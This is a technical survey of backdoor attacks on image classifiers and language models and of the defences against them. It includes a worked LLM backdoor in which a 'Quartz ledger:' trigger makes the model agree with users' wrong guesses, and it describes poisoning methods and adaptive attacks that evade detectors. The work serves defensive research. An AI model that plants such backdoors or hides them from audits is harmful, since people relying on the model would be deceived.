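# Backdoor defences and their assumptions about the attacker: why they are narrow and how to make them general

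## What is a backdoor, and what does a defence have to do?

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first such attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues described BadNets. They stamped a small patch on some of an image classifier's training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. Some authors call a backdoor a "trojan".

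The threat exists because few people build a model using only their own data and computers. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes users who train on other people's datasets, rent other people's computing platforms or download a finished model. In each case, an outsider can influence what the model learns.

To use a backdoor, an attacker has to change the model first and then, usually, the input as well, whereas an adversarial example is an input altered to fool an unmodified model. A backdoor also differs from cruder sabotage that makes a model worse at everything, which the owner can notice from its falling accuracy.

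### A worked example

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built a backdoor small enough to follow from end to end. Khilar took SmolLM2-360M, an open language model with about 360 million weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a narrow task. The task was answering questions about capital cities, many of which include a guess by the user. For example, when a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that they think it is Quito, the model learns to answer Lima anyway.

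In 12.5 per cent of the training examples, however, the question starts with "Quartz ledger:" and the target answer agrees with the user, whether or not the user is right. That is roughly 256 of about 2,050 examples, which cover 171 facts with 12 examples each. Other examples start with decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and keep their honest answers, so the model has to learn the phrase itself rather than react to any odd prefix.

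The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, is 1.00 on 96 prompts. Clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger, is 0.88 on another 96 prompts, about what it would be without the backdoor. An owner who checks the model on ordinary questions therefore sees the accuracy they expected. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 49,152. The trigger phrase, "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens long, and there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length, far too many for the owner to find it by guessing.

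*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) adds a third measure, near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model still behaves normally when the input contains a phrase that resembles the trigger. If near-trigger accuracy is low, similar phrases also activate the backdoor, so the model's owner may discover it by accident.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, give a definition that covers this case and most others. Let B(x) be 1 if the input x carries the trigger and 0 if it does not. Write y for the correct output and y* for the output the attacker wants. A backdoored model f* then does two jobs at once:

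- f*(x) = y when B(x) = 0
- f*(x) = y* when B(x) = 1

Clean accuracy estimates how well the model does the first job, and the attack success rate estimates how well it does the second. The definition barely restricts B. Triggered inputs must be rare among ordinary ones, since otherwise the two jobs conflict too often for the model to do both well. Beyond that, B can be any property of an input that a network can recognise, which is most of what makes defence difficult.

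### How a backdoor gets in

The attacker in the worked example could be someone who slips the 256 poisoned examples into a dataset and waits for others to train on it, which is called data poisoning. The attacker needs no access to the model, and the person who trains it still has everything a defence could use, including the poisoned examples.

An attacker who manipulates the training run can leave the stored dataset clean, so a defender who inspects it will find nothing. For example, a rented platform can receive clean data and alter them while it trains the model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that even a compromised piece of code is enough. They changed the part of a training program that computes the loss, the number that measures the model's errors, so that it produced poisoned inputs during training. Their attacker never sees the data or the finished model.

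The attacker can also train a backdoored model and publish it, or edit the weights of an existing model directly. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) covers backdoors of both kinds in language models. Someone who downloads such a model has the weights but not the training data, and someone who can only use it through a company's interface has neither.

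Li and colleagues point out that the attacker gains control and the defender loses it as the threat moves from a poisoned dataset to an untrusted platform to a ready-made model. Defences that need little access therefore also work when the defender has more. Defences that need more access don't always carry over to the harder situations. For example, a method that cleans datasets can't help someone who has only the model.

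### What the attacker can vary

**The form of the trigger**

In images, the classic trigger is a patch in a corner. Later attacks blended a faint pattern into the whole image, warped the image slightly or changed its style. A physical object can also be a trigger, such as sunglasses worn in front of a face-recognition camera. In text, the trigger may be a word or phrase, like "Quartz ledger:", or a manner of writing. A semantic trigger is something the input already contains or means, such as a car in a rare colour or a certain combination of words in a sentence that nobody has altered. The capital-city model would have a semantic trigger if it gave in to users whenever they asked about South America, and a defender could not remove that trigger from the prompt without removing the question.

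A backdoor trigger can be fixed, meaning it is the same in every input, or input-specific, meaning it is computed separately for each input so that no two triggered images share a pattern. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, separately distinguishes triggers that work on any input from those that work only on inputs of a certain class.

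**A backdoor can have one target or many.** BadNets sends every triggered image to one class. Other attacks send each class to a different wrong class, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov backdoored a model that counts faces in a photo so that it switches to recognising particular people. A single model can also hold several backdoors, each with its own trigger. The capital-city model has no fixed target, since its output depends on the user's guess. A search for one answer that the model gives suspiciously often would miss this backdoor.

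A **dirty-label** attack gives the poisoned examples wrong labels, as in the worked example, where a careful reader of the training data would notice that Quito is not the capital of Peru. A **clean-label** attack leaves the labels correct, so each poisoned example passes that check. NIST notes that clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned examples but are more realistic. In malware detection, for example, attackers can submit files to a shared collection, but somebody else's antivirus software labels them.

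**The amount of poisoned data.** If an attacker poisons M of the N examples in a training set, M is the poisoning count and M/N is the poisoning rate. Similar counts can give very different rates. Roughly 256 examples make up 12.5 per cent of the capital-city data, whereas the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to backdoor a 13-billion-parameter model were 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens. A defence that looks for a large poisoned share therefore rests on a quite different assumption about the attacker from one that tolerates a certain number of poisoned examples.

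A backdoor may be called "small" because its trigger is small or because the attacker poisons little data, and the two are unrelated. Trigger size is how much of one input the trigger changes, which could be a pixel, a patch, four tokens or, for a warp, every pixel. The amount of poisoned data is how many training examples the attacker has tampered with. An attacker can put a one-pixel trigger into a tenth of a dataset, or warp the whole image in a handful of examples. Assuming that the trigger is a small patch doesn't limit how many examples carry it, and a guarantee against fifty poisoned examples may hold whatever the trigger looks like.

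### Five tasks for a defender

"Defence" covers at least five jobs, and they need different things.

| Task | The question in the worked example | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the training data | Which of the 2,050 examples are poisoned? | The data, and often a network trained on them |
| Train robustly | How can one train on all 2,050 without the model learning the trick? | The data and control of the training run |
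| Judge a finished model | Does this model contain a backdoor? | Weights or query access, often with clean samples or a trusted base model |
| Judge an input at run time | Is this prompt activating a backdoor? | The input and the model's responses, sometimes its internals or clean samples |
| Remove a backdoor | Can the phrase lose its effect while clean accuracy stays at 0.88? | The weights, and usually clean samples |

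Of the 183 defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60 per cent deal with an already trained model (the last three rows of the table), and about a third intervene during training. Defences that act only before training are rare.

The right-hand column simplifies what defences need, which varies a good deal. For robust training, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assumes that the defender fully controls the training run but has no extra samples and does not know whether the dataset is poisoned. Many other defences rely on a small set of verified clean samples. Abad and colleagues call this a standard assumption in the literature, but someone who has just downloaded a scraped dataset may not have such a set.

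People who check finished models for backdoors disagree about what the defender may know. In the benchmark *ToxScreen* (2026), the defender has the weights of a language model, but neither its training data nor a clean model for comparison. The defender does know the attack objective, for instance that the backdoor would stop the model from refusing harmful requests. In the accompanying post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that defence is impossible without this knowledge, because models are full of harmless behaviour that looks like a backdoor. For example, a model answers in Spanish if a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", and a search for arbitrary triggers would flag this.

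Khilar's results suggest that the claim is too strong. The auditor in that work does not know the objective, or even that a backdoor exists, and still recovers a piece of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases. But this auditor has the trusted model from which the suspect was made and at least five clean fine-tunes of it, all of which *ToxScreen* rules out. A trusted base can apparently replace knowledge of the objective, at least in models with under 400 million parameters, because it shows what the fine-tuning added. It does not show whether the addition is malicious, so the "Respond Spanish:" objection still has some force.

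Runtime detection means judging an input when the model receives it, which is a different problem from judging the model. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes it as a game in which the defender receives either a normal model with a random input or a backdoored model with its trigger, and has to tell which. The defender no longer needs to search 10¹⁸ phrases for the trigger, because any attack input already contains it. But the defender has to decide about that particular input, often within a fraction of a second. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) requires the least access to the model, since its defender can only send inputs and read the outputs.

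Further training on clean data, a common first resort, may not remove a backdoor. Khilar gave 17 backdoored models, with trigger phrases other than "Quartz ledger:", one more pass of such training, and the attack success rate stayed at 0.99. But on six models whose trigger the method had partly recovered, just deleting the recovered token from the prompt cut the average rate from 1.00 to 0.05. In this setting at least, the hard part is finding the trigger. Some methods try to work without finding it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), for example, assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do but not which phrase triggers it.

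### Threat models and adaptive attackers

A threat model specifies what the attacker can do and know, what the defender has, and what counts as success. In a rough threat model for the capital-city example, the attacker chooses the phrase and the planted behaviour and controls the fine-tuning. The auditor has the suspect's weights, the base model and a few clean fine-tunes, but may not run the suspect. The auditor succeeds if the top-ranked candidate is one of the trigger's own tokens. Changing any of these conditions changes the problem, so two defences with similar scores may not be comparable. Authors often shorten the threat model to "white-box" for full access, "black-box" for queries only or "grey-box" for anything in between. These labels give little information about what the attacker knows of the defence.

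An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack with it in mind. Security engineers generally assume such an opponent, because defences become public. The term can mean an attacker who knows only that some defence exists or one who knows its exact formula. Khilar tested the stronger kind on the worked example and one other phrase, training the models so that the defence's own score for the trigger stayed low. Recovery fell from two out of two to none, with no loss in attack success rate (1.00) or clean accuracy (0.88). This is thin evidence, since it comes from two phrases and one training run per setting.

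Abad and colleagues found that researchers almost never test their defences against adaptive attackers and mostly use simple, visible patches with dirty labels. NIST likewise observes that most defences target image classifiers and fixed triggers. The open problem is to find a defence that relies on something the attacker cannot change without losing the backdoor, or to prove that no such defence exists under a given threat model.

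## What do defences that inspect a model or its inputs assume about the trigger?

A defence that works without the training data has to use some trace that the backdoor leaves in the model's weights or behaviour. Three early methods from 2018 and 2019, fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, each rely on a different trace, and researchers still test new attacks against them. All three started with image classifiers, where their assumptions are easiest to see.

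### Neural Cleanse: find the smallest trigger

Suppose adding a white square of 16 pixels makes a model classify any image as class 4. Making it classify every image as some other class should take a much larger change. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues use this difference to test for backdoors, assuming the defender has the model and some correctly labelled clean images. Their test measures how large a change each class requires and looks for a class that requires a suspiciously small one.

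A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for how far the pattern replaces the original pixel. Applied to an image x, it gives

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

For each class t, gradient descent then adjusts m and Δ to make the following sum as small as possible over the clean images:

loss(f(x′), t) + λ·|m|

The first term is small when the model f assigns the altered images to class t. The second is the sum of the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels the trigger covers, and λ sets the weight of this term. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the candidate trigger still causes the model to assign more than 99 per cent of the images to class t.

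This produces one candidate per class. To find an outlier among them, the defender takes the median size and then the median distance from that median, called the median absolute deviation or MAD. The anomaly index of a class is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

and a class counts as infected if its index exceeds 2 and its candidate is smaller than the median. If the median were 80 pixels and the MAD 10, for example, a candidate of 15 pixels would score 4.4.

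Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored models that recognise digits, traffic signs or faces. All six scored above 3, and their clean versions scored below 2. The recovered trigger sometimes differed from the attacker's. In two face models whose trigger covered 7 per cent of the image, the search found masks six to eleven times smaller, in a different place, that set off the same backdoor. The recovered triggers could still be used to repair the models. Putting them on clean images, keeping the correct labels and training each model on these images for one pass cut the attack success rate to below 7 per cent in all six. The same training without the triggers left the rate above 93 per cent in four of them.

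The method assumes that the trigger is small, is the same in every image and sends images of any class to one target. Wang and colleagues tested several of these assumptions. On traffic signs, the method failed to detect a square larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19 per cent of the image. The limit was 18 per cent for digits and 39 per cent for a model that tells 1,283 faces apart. The limit depends on how large a change is needed to send images to an uninfected class, which grows with the number of classes.

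The outlier test fails when too many classes are infected, because infected classes are then no longer unusual. With 43 traffic-sign classes, this happened once more than 8 had their own trigger, although the search still recovered every trigger correctly. A defender can instead skip the test and repair every class. When Wang and colleagues did this with all 43 classes infected, the average attack success rate fell to 2.83 per cent.

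A trigger that works only on images from certain classes is harder to find, because the search looks for a change that works on images from every class. Wang and colleagues suggest searching each pair of source and target class separately. For the model with 1,283 faces, this would mean about 1.6 million searches instead of the 1,283 that already took 5.2 hours.

### STRIP: blend the input with other images

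*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each input when it arrives. It blends N copies of the incoming image, each with a different clean image, and runs the blends through the model. Blending a clean 8 with a 3 or a 5 makes the prediction uncertain or changes it. If the 8 carries a trigger for class 7, the model keeps predicting 7.

The measured quantity is the average entropy of the predictions. With pₙᵢ as the probability that the model gives class i on blend n, it is

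H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ

H is 0 if the model is certain about every blend, and with ten classes it reaches 3.32 if the model gives every class equal probability for every blend. H measures how uncertain the model is about each blend, not how much its answers differ between blends, but the two usually go together. The defender computes H for clean images only and sets the threshold so that, say, 1 per cent of them fall below it. Any input whose H is below the threshold is suspect.

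At that setting, with 100 blends per image, STRIP missed 1.85 per cent of the digits with a small square. It missed no triggered images in tests on traffic signs or on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and the check took about 6 milliseconds.

Gao and colleagues also used a Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole image as the trigger, and STRIP again caught every triggered input. When they planted ten triggers with ten different targets in one model, STRIP missed at most 0.1 per cent. It therefore copes with large triggers and multiple targets, both of which cause trouble for Neural Cleanse. But it assumes that the trigger overrides everything else in the picture and still works when STRIP blends the picture with other images.

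This assumption fails when the backdoor also depends on the content of the image. Gao and colleagues trained a backdoor that responds to the trigger only in images from seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It worked on 98.2 per cent of images from those classes, but on fewer than 20 per cent of ships and trucks. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed somewhat, but a defender would need triggered examples to set the detection threshold. Gao and colleagues conclude that STRIP is not effective against such triggers.

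The capital-city backdoor would cause a similar problem. For text, Gao and colleagues suggest replacing random words instead of blending images, and expect the model to give the same answer to a triggered prompt each time. But with this backdoor, the answer would change whenever the user's guess was among the replaced words.

An adaptive attacker can also train the model to be uncertain about blends that contain the trigger. When Gao and colleagues tested this, the attack success rate stayed at 99.95 per cent and the entropies of clean and triggered images became similar. However, the entropy of clean images rose above 3.0, close to the maximum, so a defender would have noticed something odd from the clean images alone. They did not test an attacker who also tries to hide this rise.

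### Fine-pruning: remove the idle neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, combined removing neurons with further training on clean data, after finding that neither was enough alone. The defender runs clean images through the network and records the average activation, or output, of each neuron in a late layer. The defender then removes neurons, starting with those with the lowest averages, stops when accuracy on clean images begins to fall, and trains the network further on clean data.

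This method doesn't search for a trigger, so it needs no direct assumption about the trigger's size, shape or target. It instead assumes that the network has neurons used only by the backdoor, and that these are idle when no trigger is present.

Wang and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt this. They used the trigger they had recovered to choose which neurons to prune, starting with those that responded to it most strongly. The top 1 per cent of neurons in the second-to-last layer were enough to activate the backdoor, yet in the traffic-sign model they had to remove nearly 30 per cent to disable it, because other neurons could take over. This lowered clean accuracy by 5 points. In a face model with only 160 neurons in that layer, clean accuracy fell from 97.6 to 81.4 per cent, which suggests that the backdoor and the ordinary task shared many neurons. Pruning the last convolutional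 layer instead lowered it by less than a point, so the result depends heavily on which layer the defender prunes.

### The same backdoors against all three

Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, retested fine-pruning on a sunglasses backdoor that it had originally removed. They first retrained the backdoored model with different settings, such as another learning rate. In the new model, clean faces also activated the backdoor's neurons, and pruning failed. The trigger was the same, and the attacker did nothing to counter the defence. A defence can apparently depend on training details that nobody considered part of the threat model.

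They then ran the defences on nine backdoors, six of which show the pattern. The first two columns of figures give the remaining attack success rate, and the last gives the share of triggered images that STRIP missed when it rejected 3 per cent of clean ones. An asterisk means that Veldanda and Garg told Neural Cleanse the target class, which a real defender would not know.

| Backdoor | After fine-pruning | After Neural Cleanse | Missed by STRIP |
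|---|---|---|---|
| Post-it note, one target | 99.7% | 12.4% | 100% |
| Sunglasses, one target | 96.0% | 38.1%* | 10.3% |
| Fixed noise, clean label | 14.7% | 4.8%* | 43.5% |
| Photo filter over the whole image | 45.5% | 29.0% | 99.95% |
| Two shapes that must appear together | 99.6% | 99.8%* | 22.2% |
| Each class sent to the next one | 57.4% | failed | 99.2% |

Veldanda and Garg count a removal as successful if fewer than 20 per cent of attacks still work. By that standard, fine-pruning succeeded on one of the nine backdoors and Neural Cleanse on three, two of them with the asterisk. They judge that STRIP succeeded only on the sunglasses backdoor and a similar one that used lipstick. They do not report the spread across training runs, so small differences in the table mean little, but most of the gaps are large.

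Some of the failures follow directly from the assumptions. When the trigger shifts each class to the next, a triggered 3 becomes a 4 and a triggered 8 becomes a 9. The prediction still depends on the image's content, so STRIP measures the uncertainty typical of a clean image. It is more surprising that STRIP missed every case with the Post-it note, which is a fixed trigger with one target, as STRIP requires. Veldanda and Garg do not explain this result; perhaps the blending obscured the note.

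They also examined two methods with narrower assumptions. Artificial Brain Stimulation looks for a single neuron that can activate the backdoor by itself, and it failed on the backdoor that needs two shapes. A method by Qiao and colleagues requires the defender to know the size and position of the trigger, so it did not apply to most of the nine backdoors.

Veldanda and Garg attribute the failures to researchers trying too few training settings, restricting the form of the trigger and its effect, and not attacking their own assumptions. They recommend that a defence address a broad but well-defined range of threats.

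### Triggers that differ from image to image

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, argue that these defences all assume that every triggered input contains the same trigger. To test this, they hid the same short string in each image as faint noise that varied with the image. The backdoor worked on more than 99 per cent of triggered images, both on 200 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and on a set of celebrity faces.

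Pruning a fifth of the neurons in the last convolutional layer sharply reduced the success rate of two older backdoors with fixed triggers, but the attack studied by Li and colleagues still succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. They suggest that a simple fixed pattern needs only a few separate neurons, whereas a more complicated trigger may share neurons with the ordinary task. Neural Cleanse reconstructed something close to the real trigger for the older attacks, but only meaningless patterns for this one. The entropy measured by STRIP was also higher for this attack than for the older ones, which makes triggered images harder to pick out.

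Li and colleagues also took the noise computed for one image and added it to another. On ImageNet the attack success rate fell to 23.3 per cent, so the noise was specific to its image. On faces it stayed at 98.1 per cent, which means one fixed noise pattern would have worked on most faces, yet the defences did badly there too. Image-specific noise therefore cannot fully explain why they failed. Most likely, they also failed because the noise is faint and covers the whole image, which makes it hard to describe with a small mask and easy to lose when images are blended.

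A recent attack with many targets supports this reading. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, gave each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes its own nearly invisible trigger. Fine-pruning lowered the attack success rate by less than eight percentage points. For STRIP they report an AUROC between 0.31 and 0.42. On this measure 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing, so triggered images tended to look less suspicious than clean ones. The number of targets is probably not the main problem, because STRIP worked well with ten targets when the triggers were visible digits. One might expect scores below 0.5 if the blending destroys a faint trigger and leaves only extra noise.

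### Searching in the network's features

A photo filter changes every pixel by an amount that depends on the picture, so no single mask and pattern can describe it. But it may cause much the same change inside the network each time. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that earlier searches treat the trigger as a fixed pattern in the input and therefore miss changes of style. Their method, FeatureRE, instead searches the network's features, the intermediate values it computes from an image. A later method, UNICORN, uses a generative model to search the input and the features together.

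These methods don't assume that the trigger looks the same in pixels across inputs, but they do assume that one change in the features leads many inputs to the same target. FeatureRE also assumes that triggered inputs are separable from clean ones in those features. This is a form of latent separability, which many methods for filtering training data also assume.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) tested Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN on a backdoor they had planted by editing the weights directly. They measured each detector's advantage, which is how well it separates backdoored models from clean ones, with 0 equal to guessing. The average across three kinds of network and three image datasets was 0.12.

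The trigger in this test was quite ordinary, a single fixed pattern added faintly to the whole image, with one target class. The area it covers might explain why Neural Cleanse missed it, but not why the feature-space methods did. Those methods seem to depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor as well as on the form of the trigger. Choudhary and colleagues designed the edit to be hard to detect and support this with a proof, so the result does not show how the newer methods perform on the style changes they were built for.

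### Recovering a trigger from a language model

Searching for a trigger is harder in text than in images. A pixel can change slightly, so gradient descent can improve a mask step by step, but tokens are discrete. A language model also has no short list of classes to try as targets.

The earlier attempts that Khilar reviews had mixed results. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, gradient-based searches recovered about 16 per cent of the triggers in Pythia models, roughly as many as a baseline that samples random sentences. In 2025, Qin and colleagues traced triggers through a model's internal features and found semantic triggers in toy backdoors, but failed on realistic backdoors. Also in 2025, Goel and colleagues trained a model to read changes in weights, and it recovered none of 100 triggers. The best result came in 2026, when Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41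 backdoored models with no false alarms. They searched for text that takes over the model's attention, the mechanism by which it weighs earlier tokens. All of these methods have to run the suspect model.

Khilar's own method reads the weights instead. It subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from those of the suspect, which leaves a difference ΔW for each matrix. Each token k reaches a layer as a vector x(k), which the auditor measures once on the base model. The raw score of the token is the length of the vector that the difference produces from it, averaged over the matrices that take in the layer's input:

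σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW·x(k)‖

A high score means that fine-tuning has changed how the layer responds to this token. But many tokens score highly in every fine-tune of the same base. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. The auditor therefore compares clean fine-tunes with each other, takes the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) of each token's score, and computes

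z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The method keeps each token's highest z in the early layers, discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and returns the top remaining token. For the capital-city model, this is "ledger". The method needs the standardisation. Khilar scored three backdoors with and without it, and the method recovered all three triggers with it and none without it.

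Of the 14 ordinary backdoors from which this method recovered a piece of the trigger, eight were in SmolLM2-360M and six were in GPT-2-medium, an older model of similar size but different design. The method also succeeded on all six in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar reports those results separately because that model had learned the capital-city task poorly.

The score depends only on how the model reads a token, so the method can be used without knowing what the backdoor does or how many targets it has. In this respect it assumes less than Neural Cleanse, although Khilar tested only one planted behaviour. The method assumes that the trigger is a fixed phrase containing at least one recognisable piece of a word, so it would miss a trigger made of digits or very short words. If the trigger were a writing style, there would be no token to rank. If it were any question about South America, the trace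 might be spread over the names of a dozen countries. Khilar tested neither kind of trigger.

The method needs clean fine-tunes as well as the base model. These can come from a different task, but their training settings matter. When Khilar used the score to decide whether a model had a backdoor, it wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained with a lower learning rate. Rescaling the weight differences removed both false alarms.

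An attacker can move the trace by keeping the backdoor out of the layers that the method reads. When the attacker did this and disguised it, the method recovered none of 16 triggers. The adaptive attacker who trains against the method's score hid the trace less completely. In all eight models of this kind, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the network, and lost first place only when the method combined the scores. The method would have caught the trigger if it had reported about ten candidates instead of one, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms this would cause.

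A more basic limit is that the backdoor works without the trace. When Khilar reset every weight that the method reads to its value in the base model, the attack success rate was still 0.97. An attacker may therefore be able to remove the trace and keep the backdoor, as the adaptive attacks did.

It is also unclear whether the method works on large models, since Khilar tested none above 0.5 billion parameters. The AUROC of a related detector, which also uses only weights, fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

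| Method | What it assumes about the backdoor | Where the assumption failed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A small, fixed trigger sends every input to one class, and most classes are uninfected | Squares above 19% of a traffic sign; more than 8 of 43 classes infected; noise computed for each image |
| STRIP | The trigger overrides any other content and survives blending | Each class sent to the next: 99.2% missed; 1,000 faint triggers: AUROC of 0.31 to 0.42 |
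| Fine-pruning | The backdoor has its own neurons, which are idle on clean inputs | The same sunglasses trigger after training with other settings; noise computed for each image |
| FeatureRE and UNICORN | The trigger causes a regular, recognisable change in the features, even if its pixels vary | Backdoor edited into the weights: average advantage of 0.12, together with Neural Cleanse |
| Khilar's weight reading | A fixed phrase leaves its strongest trace in the early layers, and clean models from the same base are available | Backdoor kept out of those layers and disguised: 0 of 16 recovered |

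## What do defences that filter training data assume about the poisoned examples?

A defender who has the training data can look for the poisoned examples and remove them before the final training run. To find them, the defender usually first trains a network on the suspect data, which also teaches it the backdoor, and then examines its representation of each example, the list of values it computes in one of its later layers. Comparing the raw images doesn't work, because they vary too much for a small trigger to stand out.

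According to *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022), these filters assume latent separability. This means that in the class the attacker targets, the network's representations of poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters, while each other class forms a single cluster. Suppose an attacker adds a grey pixel to pictures of trucks and labels them "deer". Everything in these pictures except the pixel indicates a truck, so the network has to give the pixel a very large weight to classify them as deer, and this makes their representations unlike those of real deer.

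Defences that filter training data make assumptions about how many examples the attacker has poisoned and how those examples are labelled. Neural Cleanse can fail because of the trigger's size or shape, but the argument for filtering does not depend on either.

### Splitting each class in two

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) record the output of the last hidden layer for every training example and group these outputs by label. They compress the outputs in each class to a few dimensions, then use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide them into two groups around two centres. In their tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, k-means almost always separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

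But k-means also splits a class that contains no poison, so the defender has to decide whether either group is suspicious, for example by comparing their sizes. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, whereas a class with 10 per cent poison split about 10 to 90. A defender who expects at most p per cent of a class to be poisoned can therefore discard any group that makes up less than p per cent of the class.

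Another way is to check how well two groups fit the data. For each point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the other group. The silhouette score is the average of

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and is close to 1 for two tight, distant groups and close to 0 for an arbitrary split. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. If the score is higher, the defender discards the smaller group, which assumes that less than half of the class is poisoned.

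The third test does not assume a poisoning rate. The defender trains a new model without the suspicious group and then uses it to classify that group. If the new model classifies most of the group's "deer" as trucks, the group is probably poison. This test requires an extra training run and works only if the poisoned examples are mislabelled.

Separate clusters seem to appear only if the network has trained on the poisoned examples. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines patterns that act as triggers in models nobody has attacked. It reports that sets containing images with these triggers had similar silhouette scores to clean sets, and many clean sets scored higher.

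### Scoring examples along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead of assigning it to a group. Let R(xᵢ) be the representation of example i and R̄ the average over its class. The method subtracts R̄ from each representation, stacks the results as the rows of a matrix and computes the top right singular vector v. This is the direction in which the class varies most. The outlier score is

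τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

To see why v might point towards the poison, let ε be the poisoned share of the class and Δ the difference between the average clean and the average poisoned representation. The covariance matrix of the whole class is

(1 − ε)·Σ_clean + ε·Σ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)·ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms are the variation within each group. The third adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line between the two averages. If this is large enough, v points nearly along that line and the poisoned examples get high scores.

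Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, where Δ is the difference between the groups' averages, ε is the poisoned share, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The proof therefore requires the averages to be about 7.7σ apart with 10 per cent poison, and about 24.5σ apart with 1 per cent. The constant 6 is not tight, but the required distance grows as the poisoned share shrinks. The result is not a certificate, because a defender cannot measure Δ without knowing which examples are poisoned.

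Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each containing a small trigger, to one class. In most runs the filter removed all or nearly all of them. In the worst run it missed 57 of 250, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2 to 2.0 per cent after retraining.

### The poisoning rate as a setting

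The scores rank the examples but do not determine how many to remove. In Tran and colleagues' algorithm, the defender supplies an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples and removes 1.5 times that many from every class, because the target class is unknown.

Suppose a class has 5,000 images and the defender assumes that 5 per cent of them, or 250, are poisoned. The filter removes 375. If the attacker has poisoned 500, at least 125 poisoned images remain, even if the ranking is perfect. If the attacker has poisoned none, the defender loses 375 clean images from this class and 3,750 from the whole dataset.

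Leaving poison in the data is probably a more serious problem than losing clean images. In a test in *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021), 125 poisoned images were enough to create a one-pixel backdoor that worked 63 per cent of the time. When Qi and colleagues applied spectral signatures to clean CIFAR-10 data, they lost 15 per cent of the images, but accuracy fell only from 92.0 to 90.9 per cent. A cautious defender would therefore assume a high poisoning rate, at least when every class has thousands of examples to spare.

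Many published results avoid this problem. Hayase et al. and Qi et al. both calculated how many images to remove from the true number of poisoned images, which a real defender would not know.

### Estimating the clean data first

Spectral signatures fail when natural differences among clean examples produce more variance in one direction than the poison produces in another. Images of deer, for instance, might vary most by background, and the defence would then flag those with unusual backgrounds. Hayase and colleagues found this to be common, and their method, SPECTRE, is meant to correct for it by rescaling the data.

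It first projects the representations onto their top k singular directions, because 5,000 examples are too few to estimate a covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions. It then estimates the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean examples alone. An ordinary estimate would include the poison, so SPECTRE uses a robust estimator, which repeatedly discards points that distort the result. The next step is to whiten every projected representation h:

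h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2) (h − μ̂)

After this, the clean data have roughly the same variance in every direction, and any direction with much more variance probably comes from the poison. If Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened data, the outlier score of an example is

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

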